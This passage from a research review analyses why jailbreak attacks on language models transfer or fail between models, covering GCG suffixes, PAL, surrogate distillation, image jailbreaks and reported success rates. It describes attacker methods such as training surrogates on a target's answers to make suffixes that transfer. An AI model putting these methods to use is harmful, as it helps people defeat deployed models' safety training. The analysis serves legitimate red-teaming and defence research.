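Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. On Llama 2, the coefficient of 3.61 for suffix push multiplies the odds by about 37, which would turn a 1% chance of success into 27%. On Llama 3.2, the same rise in suffix push roughly triples the odds, which would turn a 1% chance into just under 3%.

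Suffix push was the only one of the three predictors that had a clear effect in the same direction on all four models. Orthogonal shift had a positive effect on every model when Ball and colleagues tested it alone, but a negative effect on Vicuna and Llama 2 once they included the other predictors, so it is a poor basis for an explanation. On its own, similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation on any model, so a suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another about a similar subject.

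The size of the suffix-push effect is less surprising than it looks, because the refusal direction is by construction closely tied to whether the model refuses, and Ball and colleagues measured the push with the suffix already in place. They usefully show where in the model a successful suffix acts, but moving the model away from refusing is already close to making it not refuse. An attacker with query-only access would need harder-to-get evidence that a suffix with a large push on the surrogate also has a large push on the target, which can't be obtained from regressions within one model.

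The comparison between models is much smaller, with only one pair of models and 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. None of the predictors had a significant effect on transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which left little variation for the regression to explain.

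The researchers also tried to use their findings to change how often attacks succeeded. When they reworded requests, attacks tended to succeed less often as refusal connectivity rose, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed GCG's loss and tested six settings for each change. At the best setting, rewarding suffix push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Picking the best setting after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a gain. These experiments support a modest causal role for the predictors, but the researchers didn't test whether the new suffixes transferred better to other models.

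### Why suffixes fail on another model

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examine why some jailbreaks fail on other models. They propose that a suffix draws the source model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent by exploiting details of that model's weights. Those details differ in another model, so the suffix no longer draws focus away from the harmful words. They call this reliance on the source model *distributional dependency*.

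To measure focus, they asked a model to complete a short sentence about the prompt's intent, then deleted parts of the prompt to see how much each deletion changed the answer. In one example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total importance on its source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only 35% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The share for a longer, readable jailbreak written by PAIR fell slightly less, from 67% to 43%. These percentages describe one request, but across AdvBench the importance scores also changed more between the two models for GCG than for PAIR.

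In another test, they cut the GCG suffix in half and swapped the halves. Its share of importance on the source model fell from 63% to 40%. They take this as further evidence that the suffix depends on the source. But the test shows only that token order matters, and order can matter on every model, so a string can be sensitive to order and still transfer. For example, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, examined a four-word trigger that an earlier team had built to make GPT-2 produce offensive text. Only 6 of the 24 possible orderings still worked, yet the original trigger also worked unchanged on OPT-350M.

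The transfer results from Lin and colleagues only partly fit their explanation. They optimised GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat for the requests in AdvBench and tested them on six other models. The first column of numbers gives the share of answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. The last gives GPT-3.5's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5.

| Target | No refusal phrase | Harmfulness |
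|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 3.23 |
| Mixtral-7B-Instruct | 96.1% | 3.24 |

The suffixes seemed to work best on models with weaker defences. They had the lowest success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the target in the table most similar to the source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. This suggests that dependence on the source was not the main reason they failed on other models. Vicuna had only supervised training on example answers, while the Llama 2 chat models had further training from human feedback. Ball and colleagues note that Vicuna fails to refuse some harmful requests even without a suffix, so part of its 92.3% rate may not be due to the attack.

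Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success adds some uncertainty. On o1-preview, 43.3% of answers contained no refusal phrase, compared with 27.2% on GPT-4, but the average harmfulness was lower on o1-preview. Many of the answers that counted as successes were presumably evasive or useless. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges often mistake the absence of a refusal for a successful jailbreak. This problem can't explain the Llama results, since both measures show almost complete failure there.

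PAIR's readable prompts, also made on Llama-2-7B-Chat, drew responses without refusal phrases from Llama-2-13B-Chat 56.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GCG. This is the better evidence for Lin and colleagues' account, because the source and target models stayed the same and only the kind of attack changed. Gibberish optimised for one model's weights seems to lose more of its effectiveness on another model than ordinary language does. This result also agrees with the finding that persona prompts transfer more often than ciphers.

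### Do the explanations conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies examined different things. Angell and colleagues compared pairs of models, using mostly ready-made prompts, and asked which pairs share weaknesses. Ball and colleagues mostly compared suffixes within a single model and asked which ones work on many requests. Lin and colleagues took attacks from one source and asked why they lose their effect elsewhere.

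A simple explanation can fit most of the results. Suppose each target complies once a prompt pushes it far enough away from refusal, and only part of the prompt's push on the source model carries over to the target. If a suffix has a push of 5 on a resistant source and 60% carries over, the target receives 3, so it will comply if it needs 2 but refuse if it needs 4. In the opposite direction, a search on the less resistant model might stop at a push of 2.5. If 60% carries over again, the resistant model receives only 1.5, which is too little to make it comply.

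In this model, more of a suffix's push would carry over to the target when the two models have similar representations, and less would carry over when the suffix is fitted too closely to the source. Stronger safety training would increase the push that the target requires. That would explain why transfer can work better in one direction than the other, and why suffixes from Llama 2 can succeed on Vicuna but fail on a larger Llama 2. It would also explain why a prompt that is very strong on the source is more likely to transfer, since it can lose some of its push and still have enough left. None of the papers tests this model as a whole, and treating refusal as a single quantity leaves out whatever the orthogonal shifts represent.

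Researchers still disagree about the role of safety training. Angell and colleagues conclude that transfer results from aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". But the results on suffixes suggest that the target's safety training strongly affects whether a given attack transfers, possibly more than the similarity of the two models does. A cleaner test would be to optimise suffixes on one source, send them to targets that are equally hard to jailbreak by other means, and check whether targets more similar to the source comply more often. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues ran such a test, and Meade and colleagues dispute that gibberish suffixes transfer reliably between safety-trained models at all.

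Jailbreaks that look as different as readable prompts and ciphers may also succeed through a common mechanism inside a model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction in a model's activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, quite different classes less effective. This result does not show whether two models share that mechanism.

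None of these studies compares how two models' losses rank the small changes that PAL and GCQ choose between, which is the kind of similarity most relevant to surrogate-guided attacks. The closest evidence comes from earlier tests of attacks. The agreement that Zhao and colleagues measured seemed to vary with the current suffix, which a single similarity score for the pair would miss. The Vicuna models that Hayase and colleagues tested differed considerably as guides, even though they belong to one family. An attacker who can see the target's logprobs can measure agreement directly with a small probe set instead of inferring it from representations.

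## Making the surrogate resemble the target

An attacker who wants a better-matched surrogate could train one on the target's answers. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that developers often train open-weight models on conversations with commercial ones, so an attacker can download a partial imitation for free. PAL's surrogate, Vicuna, was trained on answers from an early version of ChatGPT. But OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT considerably, and Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *LoFT* that repeating such large-scale training for each new version would be expensive. Researchers have therefore tested whether training on fewer answers can make a surrogate similar enough to be useful.

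### Retraining during the attack

PAL's optional last step retrains the surrogate on the target's answers to the latest candidates. PAL has already collected these answers, so retraining requires no extra queries. Many of the answers are only a token or two long, because PAL stops scoring a candidate once the target's answer differs from the goal string.

Retraining brought the two models' losses closer together. In the runs against Llama-2-13B, both losses fell during the search with retraining, instead of only the target's. Sitawarin and colleagues believe this is why PAL generally works better with retraining. Their success rates are weaker support for that view. Each cell below gives the result without retraining, then with it.

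| Target | Harmful answer | Exact goal string | Average queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% → 42% | 38% → 36% | 10,700 → 13,400 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 78% → 84% | 28% → 18% | 1,700 → 2,800 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 70% → 74% | 16% → 12% | 3,700 → 6,100 |

With 50 requests per target, retraining increased the number of successes by three on one GPT-3.5 version and by two on the other, but reduced it by three on Llama-2-7B. The total across the three targets rose from 98 to 100.

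Fifty requests are too few to show differences this small. Suppose retrained PAL succeeded on the same 39 requests as before and on three more. Even if retraining had no effect, three changed results would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time. To reach the usual 5% significance level, at least six results would have to change, all in the same direction, a difference of 12 percentage points. If the two versions were tested on separate sets of requests, each would need about 670 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 78% to 84%.

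The explanation based on losses is harder to reconcile with how often the targets produced the exact goal string. If retraining helped the search lower a target's loss, that target should have produced the string more often, but all three produced it less often. These drops are small enough to be due to chance.

Successful attacks also took more queries on average with retraining. Extra successes on harder requests could explain part of this increase, but not easily all of it. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, retraining gave two more successes. If the other 35 took as many queries as they did without retraining, those two would have needed about 48,000 each, nearly twice PAL's limit.

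With retraining, the average cost of a success rose from $0.53 to $0.88 on that target, from $0.24 to $0.40 on the 0613 version, and from $1.54 to $1.93 on Llama-2-7B. Sitawarin and colleagues used the same price per query with and without retraining, so these increases reflect only the extra queries. Including the computing time for retraining would widen the gap.

### Distillation on harmless answers

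*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student behaves like the teacher. For an attacker, the teacher is the target and the student is the surrogate. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, an earlier account of their 20-model comparison, tested distillation on three pairs of models from different families:

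- Llama 3.1 8B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 7B as student
- Qwen 2.5 7B as teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as student
- Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student

Each teacher answered about 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests, and never received a harmful request. The student trained on those answers. It also trained on its own refusals of harmful requests, because a model can lose its safety training when it learns something new.

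Internal similarity increased in all three pairs. The Gemma and Qwen pair rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42 on the nearest-neighbour measure. This means that the two models shared about 44% of their nearest-neighbour prompts before training and about 59% after. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Similarity rose steeply at the start of training and then levelled off, so training on fewer answers might have had much the same effect.

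The similarity measure may overstate the change because Angell and colleagues computed it on 10,000 Alpaca prompts, and the students were also trained on Alpaca. Part of the increase could be specific to prompts the students had already seen.

The researchers tested transfer in two ways, before and after distillation. First, they took ready-made jailbreaks that worked well on the student and measured how well those worked on the teacher. Second, they used GCG to optimise new suffixes on the student. Both kinds of jailbreak transferred better after distillation, for all three pairs and however strictly the researchers defined "worked well".

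The first test measures how reliably success on the student predicts success on the teacher, not how many working prompts an attacker ends up with. Suppose 1,000 prompts work on the student before distillation, and 400 of them also work on the teacher. If 500 work on the student afterwards and 300 of those work on the teacher, the transfer rate has risen from 40% to 60%, but the attacker has fewer prompts that work on the teacher. The higher rate would still help an attacker who can send the teacher only a few queries.

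Distilling one model into another from the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, barely changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues suggest that a student's capacity limits how closely it can match its teacher, and that models in the same family are often near that limit already because of their shared origins. An attacker whose surrogate comes from the target's family may therefore gain little from distillation.

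These results are stronger evidence about what causes transfer than the comparison of 20 models, where similar safety training could explain the shared weaknesses. Distillation was the only change to the student, and the student wasn't trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so the increase in transfer can't come from directly copying the teacher's refusals.

But besides changing a model's internal representations, distillation changes how the student words its answers, and it may change how easily the student can be jailbroken. To test whether likeness to the target explains the rise in transfer, researchers could train the same student on an unrelated model's answers and attack the original target again. If transfer rose just as much, likeness to that target would not be the reason. Angell and colleagues describe no such test, but two other studies include something close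 to it.

### Whose answers does the surrogate need?

Shah and colleagues reasoned that a surrogate only has to match the target on requests similar to those used in the attack, because GCG searches there. They collected answers from Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to requests worded much like harmful ones, and discarded the refusals. They then trained two Vicuna models on each target's remaining answers and optimised suffixes on those models.

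The training sets contained 21,195 answers from Claude, 48,694 from GPT-3.5 and 18,568 from GPT-4. Many other queries ended in refusals. Based on the reported share of usable answers, the researchers sent about 116,000 queries to Claude, 172,000 to GPT-3.5 and 31,000 to GPT-4.

Testing every training set against every target showed whether training on a target's own answers helps most. The table reports human judgments of whether the answers to the attacks were relevant and harmful.

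| Source of the training answers | Success on Claude 2 | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 43.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 14.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

No target was most vulnerable to a surrogate trained on its own answers. Training the surrogate on GPT-3.5's answers did improve the attack on GPT-3.5, but training it on Claude's answers improved the attack about four times as much. The gains reported in the paper's summary (39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude) all come from surrogates trained on a different model's answers.

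Shah and colleagues suggest that Claude's data worked best because Claude's variations were closer in wording to the original harmful requests. That may be right, but then the quality of the training data would matter more than the surrogate's likeness to the target. Discarding the refusals also kept the surrogate from learning which requests the target refuses.

Some of the gain on GPT-3.5 also reflects a weak baseline. Before any training, suffixes optimised on four local models succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for those optimised on the two Vicuna models. Using more surrogates therefore helped more than training the two Vicuna models on GPT-3.5's own answers. Claude's data raised the four-model rate to 35.6%, a 1.7-fold improvement compared with the ninefold one in the table.

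Training on GPT-4's answers raised the share of GPT-4's responses that contained no refusal from 37% to 90%, but only about 1% were harmful. Most were about football, whatever the request, because the suffix contained that word. This suggests that many requests shared one suffix. If so, some of the differences in the table could be due to a few suffixes that happened to work well or badly.

In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the target's answers to instructions that were almost all harmless. They then optimised jailbreaks against this surrogate and sent the target three for each harmful request. The table shows success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by an automated classifier.

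| Attack and target | No training | 1,000 answers | 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| AutoDAN on GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| GCG on GPT-4o mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| AutoDAN on GPT-4o mini | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The 92% rate depends heavily on the judge. It was 52% when Mu and colleagues instead counted answers without a stock refusal phrase. The gains on GPT-4o mini were small and depended on the requests. AutoDAN's success there rose only from 3% to 5% on 60 more specific requests from another collection.

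Part of the improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo had little to do with how closely the surrogate resembled the target. As scored by the classifier, GCG failed on the untrained surrogate for all 50 requests, so there were no successful jailbreaks to transfer. After training, it succeeded on the surrogate every time. Training on almost any answers might have had this effect if it made the surrogate less likely to refuse.

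One comparison helps separate the two effects. They also trained the surrogate on Alpaca's original answers, which an older OpenAI model had written. This raised GCG's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 50% without using any of the target's answers. Replacing the original answers with the target's raised it to 92%. Even with only 50 requests, chance is unlikely to explain this 42-point gap. When success was measured by counting refusal phrases, however, the rates were 34% and 52%, a gap that chance could explain.

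Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether resembling a particular target helps, and it suggests that both effects matter. More than half of the improvement came from training on answers that weren't the target's, but the target's own answers probably helped too. The older OpenAI model may also have resembled GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of resemblance.

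The choice of surrogate mattered even more than the answers. Mu and colleagues trained four other local models on the same 20,000 answers, including Vicuna 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B. GCG jailbroke each of them on all or nearly all requests, but none of the resulting prompts worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lack of safety training can't fully explain these failures, because one of the four models, Llama 2 7B Chat, is hard to jailbreak. Mu and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why training on harmless answers works.

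### Learning only which prompts work

To choose candidates, a surrogate only has to predict which prompts will do best on the target. It doesn't have to write answers like the target's, so a much smaller model might be enough.

In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) train a small neural network to predict how harmful the target's answer will be for a given suffix. The attack generates random variations of a suffix, as GCQ does, but the network picks which ones to send to the target. A separate classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the network learns from the scores collected so far. The attack needs only text from the target and has no separate data-collection stage, because every query both tests a suffix and trains the network.

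The network's early predictions are unreliable, so the attack also favours suffixes whose scores are uncertain. For example, it might rank a suffix with a predicted score of 0.25 and an uncertainty bonus of 0.15 above one with a score of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.02. This helps it avoid settling on the first suffix that does moderately well.

Jawad and colleagues report success rates above 80% on models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But these rates are for the whole attack, so they can't be used to tell how much the network contributes. Unlike GCQ's surrogate, the network starts with no information about how language models behave. If the first few hundred suffixes all get the same refusal, their scores will be close to zero and the network will have almost nothing to learn from.

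In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such predictions carry over to new requests. They reworded each of 80 harmful requests in 75 ways, using a single method, and sent every version to the target 20 times, for a total of 120,000 queries per target. Repeating each prompt let them measure its success rate, and many prompts succeeded on only some of the tries.

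They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare two versions of the same request and predict which had the higher success rate. Predicting the rates themselves was less accurate, at about 60%, because some topics are much easier to jailbreak than others. Comparing versions of one request avoids this problem. The training used 60 of the requests, and the table shows accuracy on the other 20, where guessing would score about 50%.

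| Target | Which version gets more harmful answers | Which version gets fewer short refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | 73.5% | 79.2% |

The surrogate was better at predicting refusals than harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because harmfulness depends on a judge model's assessment, whereas they identified refusals by length alone. They also left out pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, so the surrogate didn't have to make the closest comparisons, which are probably the hardest.

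Some of what the surrogate learned carried over to unfamiliar requests, but part of it was specific to the requests it had trained on. For new versions of familiar requests, it predicted the more harmful one with 83% to 84% accuracy on all three targets. On unfamiliar requests, its accuracy fell to between 69% and 79%.

Zhang and colleagues also used the surrogate to decide which prompts to try first. This reduced the expected number of queries before the first success by 62% to 88%, depending on the target and the set of requests. The largest reduction in absolute terms was on Qwen, from 126.8 queries to 16.2.

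These savings are partly due to an inefficient baseline, which tries a failing prompt 20 times before moving on. A random prompt succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the target and the requests. If all requests were equally easy, an attacker who tried a different random prompt each time would need only about 1.4 to 3.3 attempts. The real number would be higher because some requests are much harder than others. Still, the surrogate's advantage over this simpler method is probably much smaller than the reported savings.

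Training the surrogate also took 120,000 queries, while using it saved only about 9 to 110 queries per request. An attacker would have to attack nearly 1,100 new requests to make up for the training queries at the largest saving, and around 13,000 at the smallest.

### The link with model extraction

*Model extraction* means copying a proprietary model's behaviour by querying it. Sitawarin and colleagues describe PAL as a combination of a query attack, a transfer attack and model extraction, since retraining makes the surrogate copy the target near the current suffix. Papernot and colleagues also used extraction in their attacks on digit classifiers, where they trained a substitute on the target's labels.

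An attacker's surrogate only has to help find or rank prompts, so it doesn't need to perform well on most tasks, as a replacement for a commercial model would. After training on 1,000 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B Instruct was much more useful for finding jailbreaks, though it still wasn't a replacement for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a surrogate that predicts a model's safety decisions has in effect stolen the logic behind them. Their results show only that the surrogate learned to rank one kind of rewording, and they acknowledge that they did not test it on other attacks. It may have learned which features of those rewordings tend to trigger refusals without learning how the target decides what is harmful.

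The number of queries matters less if many attacks can share the same surrogate. Mu and colleagues spread their 1,000 training queries over 50 requests, or 20 each, then used three more per request to test the finished prompts. They succeeded on 12% of requests, as measured by a version of PAL's exact-string test. PAL with retraining also reached 12%, but its successful attacks took 6,100 queries on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies attacked different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and each 12% represents only six requests.

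An attacker who uses a shared surrogate only has to make it resemble the target once, but the surrogate can become outdated when the provider updates the target. PAL keeps up with the current target by retraining its surrogate on fresh answers at every step, but the retraining has to help enough within a single attack to justify the extra work. Collecting answers in advance also lets the attacker ask harmless questions, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

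It is less clear that harmless answers are enough to imitate a well-defended commercial model. Angell and colleagues distilled only from open-weight models. Mu and colleagues imitated two commercial models. GPT-4o mini was the more resistant of the two, and imitating it with 20,000 of its answers barely improved GCG's results against it.

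## Where these attacks succeed and fail across models

The weak results on GPT-4o mini are not unusual. Attacks developed on local models have jailbroken some commercial models on most of the requests tried and others on almost none. Far more experiments have tested pure transfer than surrogate guidance, which can succeed even where pure transfer fails.

### The commercial models of 2023

Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise three suffixes on the same 25 harmful requests. Two came from separate runs, each using both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. The third run added two models from Guanaco, another open-weight family. They then joined the three suffixes into a fourth, longer one and tested all four on 388 new requests. The table shows how often each commercial model complied.

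| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

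The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked on it, which gives the attacker four tries per request. The extra tries help more when the suffixes succeed on different requests. If each suffix worked on 30% of requests, the combined rate would be 30% if they all worked on the same ones and 76% if their successes were independent. On GPT-4, no single suffix worked on more than 34.5% of requests.

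Zou and colleagues give more than one success rate for GPT-4, which may explain why later papers disagree about it. Their table has 46.9%, while their overview of results has 53.6% for GPT-4 and 87.9% for GPT-3.5. Their introduction gives rates of "up to 84%" for the two models together. They do not explain the differences. The table is the safest source because it includes the number of requests and the rule for counting successes. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests when nothing was added, so the four suffixes raised its rate by about 39 percentage points.

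Optimising the suffix on more models raised the attack success rate on some targets but not others. Adding the Guanaco models raised it from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Some of this difference may be due to luck, since the comparison is between one suffix and the better of two. Joining the suffixes together raised the success rate substantially on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

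### Claude's low rate and Vicuna's origins

The 2.1% rate on Claude 2 amounts to about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface, which the API did not have, had lowered it. In many cases Claude produced no text, apparently because the filter had rejected the prompt before it reached the model. If so, the low rate is partly due to the filter.

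They also suggested that success rates were unusually high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, making it a rough imitation of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. They proposed testing this explanation by training imitations of Claude or GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether attacks on those models improved.

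In their own paper, suffixes optimised on Llama models trained on Claude's answers transferred better, on average, to a group of black-box models than suffixes from their other sources. That average doesn't show whether the gain occurred on Claude, as the hypothesis predicts. Later experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that it may not have, because surrogates trained on Claude's answers helped most against GPT-3.5, and attacks using them never succeeded against Claude 2.

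The results on Google's PaLM 2 also fit the hypothesis poorly. Vicuna did not learn from PaLM 2, yet a Vicuna suffix succeeded on it nearly as often as on GPT-3.5 (31.7% and 34.3%). PaLM 2 did have more chances to fail, as explained below, but imitation still probably explains only part of the pattern. Each target's training and filters probably explain much of the rest.

### Thirteen open models

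Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, because researchers know which version they are testing and can rule out hidden filters. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 such models. They made three suffixes from each group of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and three more from Vicuna-7B alone.

The evaluation measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate without it. This is stricter than a plain success rate, which also counts requests the model would have answered anyway. But the test favoured the attacker by using the same 25 requests on which the suffixes had been optimised.

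Transfer was still inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes made only on Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in success rate was zero. Meade and colleagues counted any decrease as zero, so an average of zero means that none of the suffixes raised the rate. But with 25 requests and three suffixes per group, the test could easily miss a true rate of a few percent.

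The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models resisted the suffixes, and their developers had used *preference optimisation* for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other models had learned to refuse, if at all, by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means imitating example answers. One of these, OpenChat-3.5-7B, also resisted the suffixes, even though it lacked preference optimisation for safety.

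Meade and colleagues used the resistant models as surrogates, optimising suffixes on each of the six preference-optimised models and on three pairs of them. None of these nine sources produced suffixes that worked on either Llama 2 model unless the search had used that model directly. Even within the Llama 2 family, suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version failed on the 13-billion one, and vice versa. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised even that model's attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, so some sources yielded few working suffixes that could have transferred.

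How often a model refused plain requests did not reliably predict how well it resisted attacks. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, and Llama-2-7B-Chat never did. But they conclude that this kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse without making it much more resistant to optimised suffixes. A surrogate that refuses the same plain requests as its target may therefore still be much easier to jailbreak.

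One study describes the preference-optimised models it tested as extremely hard to jailbreak. That holds for GCG under the study's conditions, but not for every attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on Llama-2-7B by combining a template with random search.

Meade and colleagues reproduced GCG's transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo. They call transfer *consistent* if a suffix made on one source works on most other models, and a method *reliable* if most of its runs produce good suffixes. GCG met neither standard, but an attacker may need only one good suffix for one target.

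### Pairs tested with and without feedback

For a few pairs of models, separate experiments give a rate for pure transfer and another for surrogate guidance.

| Surrogate | Target | Pure transfer | Surrogate-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | No increase (Meade and colleagues) | 48% (PAL) |
| Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 0%, exact strings | 38.8%, exact strings (GCQ) |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% (Zou and colleagues) | 70% and 78%, later versions (PAL) |

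The guided attack did better in every row, but only the second row compares both attacks within a single study, using the same goal and the same strings. In the other rows, the guided attack optimised a new suffix for each request and could make up to 25,000 queries, whereas the transferred suffixes had to work on many requests. Much of the gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat also came from querying the target, since RAL reached 26% without a surrogate.

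The second row also shows that the same pair of models can look almost perfectly matched or completely mismatched, depending on what counts as success. Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes made on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, but they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

### Image jailbreaks

Transfer has been harder to find when the attacker alters a picture instead of text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images to jailbreak one or several models at a time, drawing on more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. The images worked on the models used to make them but had little or no effect on others, even when the models shared a vision component or a language model.

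One study found partial transfer only between near-copies, such as two training checkpoints of one model, or models that started out identical and were trained on slightly different data. Optimising attacks on a larger group of models very similar to the target improved the results. An outsider attacking a commercial model is unlikely to have access to models that similar.

These results concern pure transfer of jailbreaks. On a different task, changing what a model recognizes in a picture, Zhang and colleagues had some success transferring images to Claude Opus 4.

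### Newer models and the direction of transfer

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. It attacked each model directly, so these results measure how well each model resists attacks, not whether attacks transfer between models. Attacks had the lowest average success rate on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, at 16.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23.2%. The average on GPT-3.5-Turbo was 59.2%.

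Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, had an average attack success rate of 61.8%, higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Which models seemed resistant also depended on the attack, as the results for two of the 13 attacks show.

| Target | Template and random search | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 95.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0% | 81.0% |
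| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 79.5% |

o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem almost immune to the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, but not to ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to present the request as a harmless-looking task. The failure of one kind of prompt to transfer to a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that other kinds will fail too.

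To test transfer, Xu and colleagues made prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then tried them on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Average success on the new models ranged from 3.7% for ciphers to 43.4% for the template with random search. Angell and colleagues also found that ciphers transfer badly.

A surrogate-based attacker works on a small open model and wants to reach a large commercial one, but this experiment mostly tests transfer in the wrong direction. All the targets were open models, and two of the sources were much larger than any of them. The averages also combine every pairing of source and target, so readers can't see the results for the pairs that matter most.

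Xu and colleagues found that prompts from three attacks worked better on target models than on the source models used to make them. They divided the success rate on each target by the rate on its source and averaged the ratios. They suggest that prompts that fail on a well-defended source may still work on a weaker target. That is plausible, but averaging ratios exaggerates the effect when some source rates are close to zero. For example, DrAttack succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2.5% of the time, so if 10% of its prompts from that source had worked on a target, the ratio would have been 4.

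The last column below instead divides the average transfer rate by the average source rate, taking the source rates from their direct tests.

| Attack | Average on the four sources | Average on the new targets | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |

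By this measure, all three attacks were less effective on average when transferred to another model. A weak target can still be easier to jailbreak than the model used to create the prompts.

### Deployed systems in 2026

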